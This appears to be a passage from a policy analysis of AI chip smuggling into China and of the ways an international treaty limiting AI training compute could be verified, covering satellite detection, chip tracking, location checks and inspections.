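Many chips have reached China despite the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

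The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, but only around 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One started from indictments and press investigations into chips diverted from legal supply chains. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly nine-tenths of which come from two cases. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

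The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling has come to light. Before any discount for doubtful cases, the 282,000 known chips would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent had been detected, and 2.8 million if only 10 percent had.

For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The combined estimate averages simulated results from both.

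Earlier estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that around 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. An error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

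Trade records provide a separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, counted only cases it could document, including 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and considers its findings almost certainly an understatement.

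The chip controls are American law, and Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so weak Chinese enforcement can't explain most of the smuggling. It occurred even though Washington treats the matter as one of national security and one company designs most of the chips. A treaty might make smuggling harder, because Chinese police would have to pursue sellers who now advertise openly.

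Beijing can influence chip purchases when it wants to. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. This is only modest evidence that China could close the black market, because stopping large companies from making declared purchases is much easier than finding smuggled servers.

Past smuggling would also complicate the start of a treaty. Governments would first need to know who owned the existing chips, and buyers of smuggled chips might hide them for fear of American penalties. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline could help.

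### What outsiders can see without permission

Satellites can look for large data centres without the host government's consent. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

The table shows these sizes and how long each site would take to reach the plan's two training thresholds, assuming training runs at 40 percent of the chips' full speed.

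| H100s at the site | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it | Time to 10^25 operations (licence needed) | Time to 10^27 operations (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing the ban than the licence. A developer would need close to 100,000 H100s to break the ban within a year, but could avoid the training licence by using a building that looked like a hotel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, would be even harder to enforce by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit on training as 10^24 operations, with monitoring starting at 16 H100s.

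Deliberate concealment makes data centres of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more than outside researchers can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The images can help inspectors decide where to look, but inspectors would still have to find out what the computers are doing.

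The thresholds may also become less meaningful over time. As developers find more efficient methods, a model with a given ability needs less computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limits. Smaller sites, which are the hardest to find, would then become dangerous. Caputo argued in early 2025 that rules based on the size of the first, largest stage of training assume that this stage produces most of a model's ability. If later training or longer reasoning contributes more, a company could stay under the limit and still build a leading model.

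### Whose honesty each method needs

Other methods depend to different degrees on help from inside the country.

| Method | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | They miss small or well-hidden sites |
| National intelligence | Nobody's, in principle | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | A few manufacturers, including Chinese ones | It doesn't find chips already sold |
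| Remote location checks | The chip's owner, who must keep it connected | Owners may tamper with the chip |
| Electricity records | Power companies | Some factories also use steady power all day |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders willing to take a risk | A loyal or frightened team may stay silent |
| Inspectors and monitoring devices | The host government | Local officials could delay or warn a site |

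Chip tracking currently depends relatively little on China's honesty. Most advanced AI chips depend on a Taiwanese manufacturer, three makers of specialised memory, and a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Under a treaty, most new chips could therefore be tracked from the factory without relying on Chinese officials, but counting the chips made in China would require inspectors there.

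A location check can then show whether a chip is still where it should be. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this approach as feasible and unintrusive. However, such checks only detect a violation, and somebody still has to investigate it and punish the owner.

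Nvidia now uses a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but its experience with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its hardware, shows why inspections may still be necessary. Press investigators found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to Mollman, Huang testified that Megaspeed seemed not to want inspectors to look at some of the boxes, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang still did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. A supplier can stop selling to a customer that refuses an inspection, but a treaty body would need a government to give its inspectors access.

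Inspectors inside a data centre would also need to know what the chips were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to find out. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each could expose a violation that the others missed, so a local official who falsified one kind of record might still be caught. However, the researchers expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until they are developed much further.

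Rules on AI research would be the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in two leading models were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A team with that much equipment could work in an ordinary office. Testing an idea at full scale needs far more chips, which makes the later stages of a secret project easier to find.

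Scher suggests international search warrants, partly because national authorities might be lenient with their own researchers. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve a search at short notice, leaving local officials less time to warn a favoured company. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

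Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the most important practical question for a treaty. Governments could start to answer it now by testing location checks on exported chips and trying to defeat them. These tests would show how often the checks fail before a treaty depended on them.
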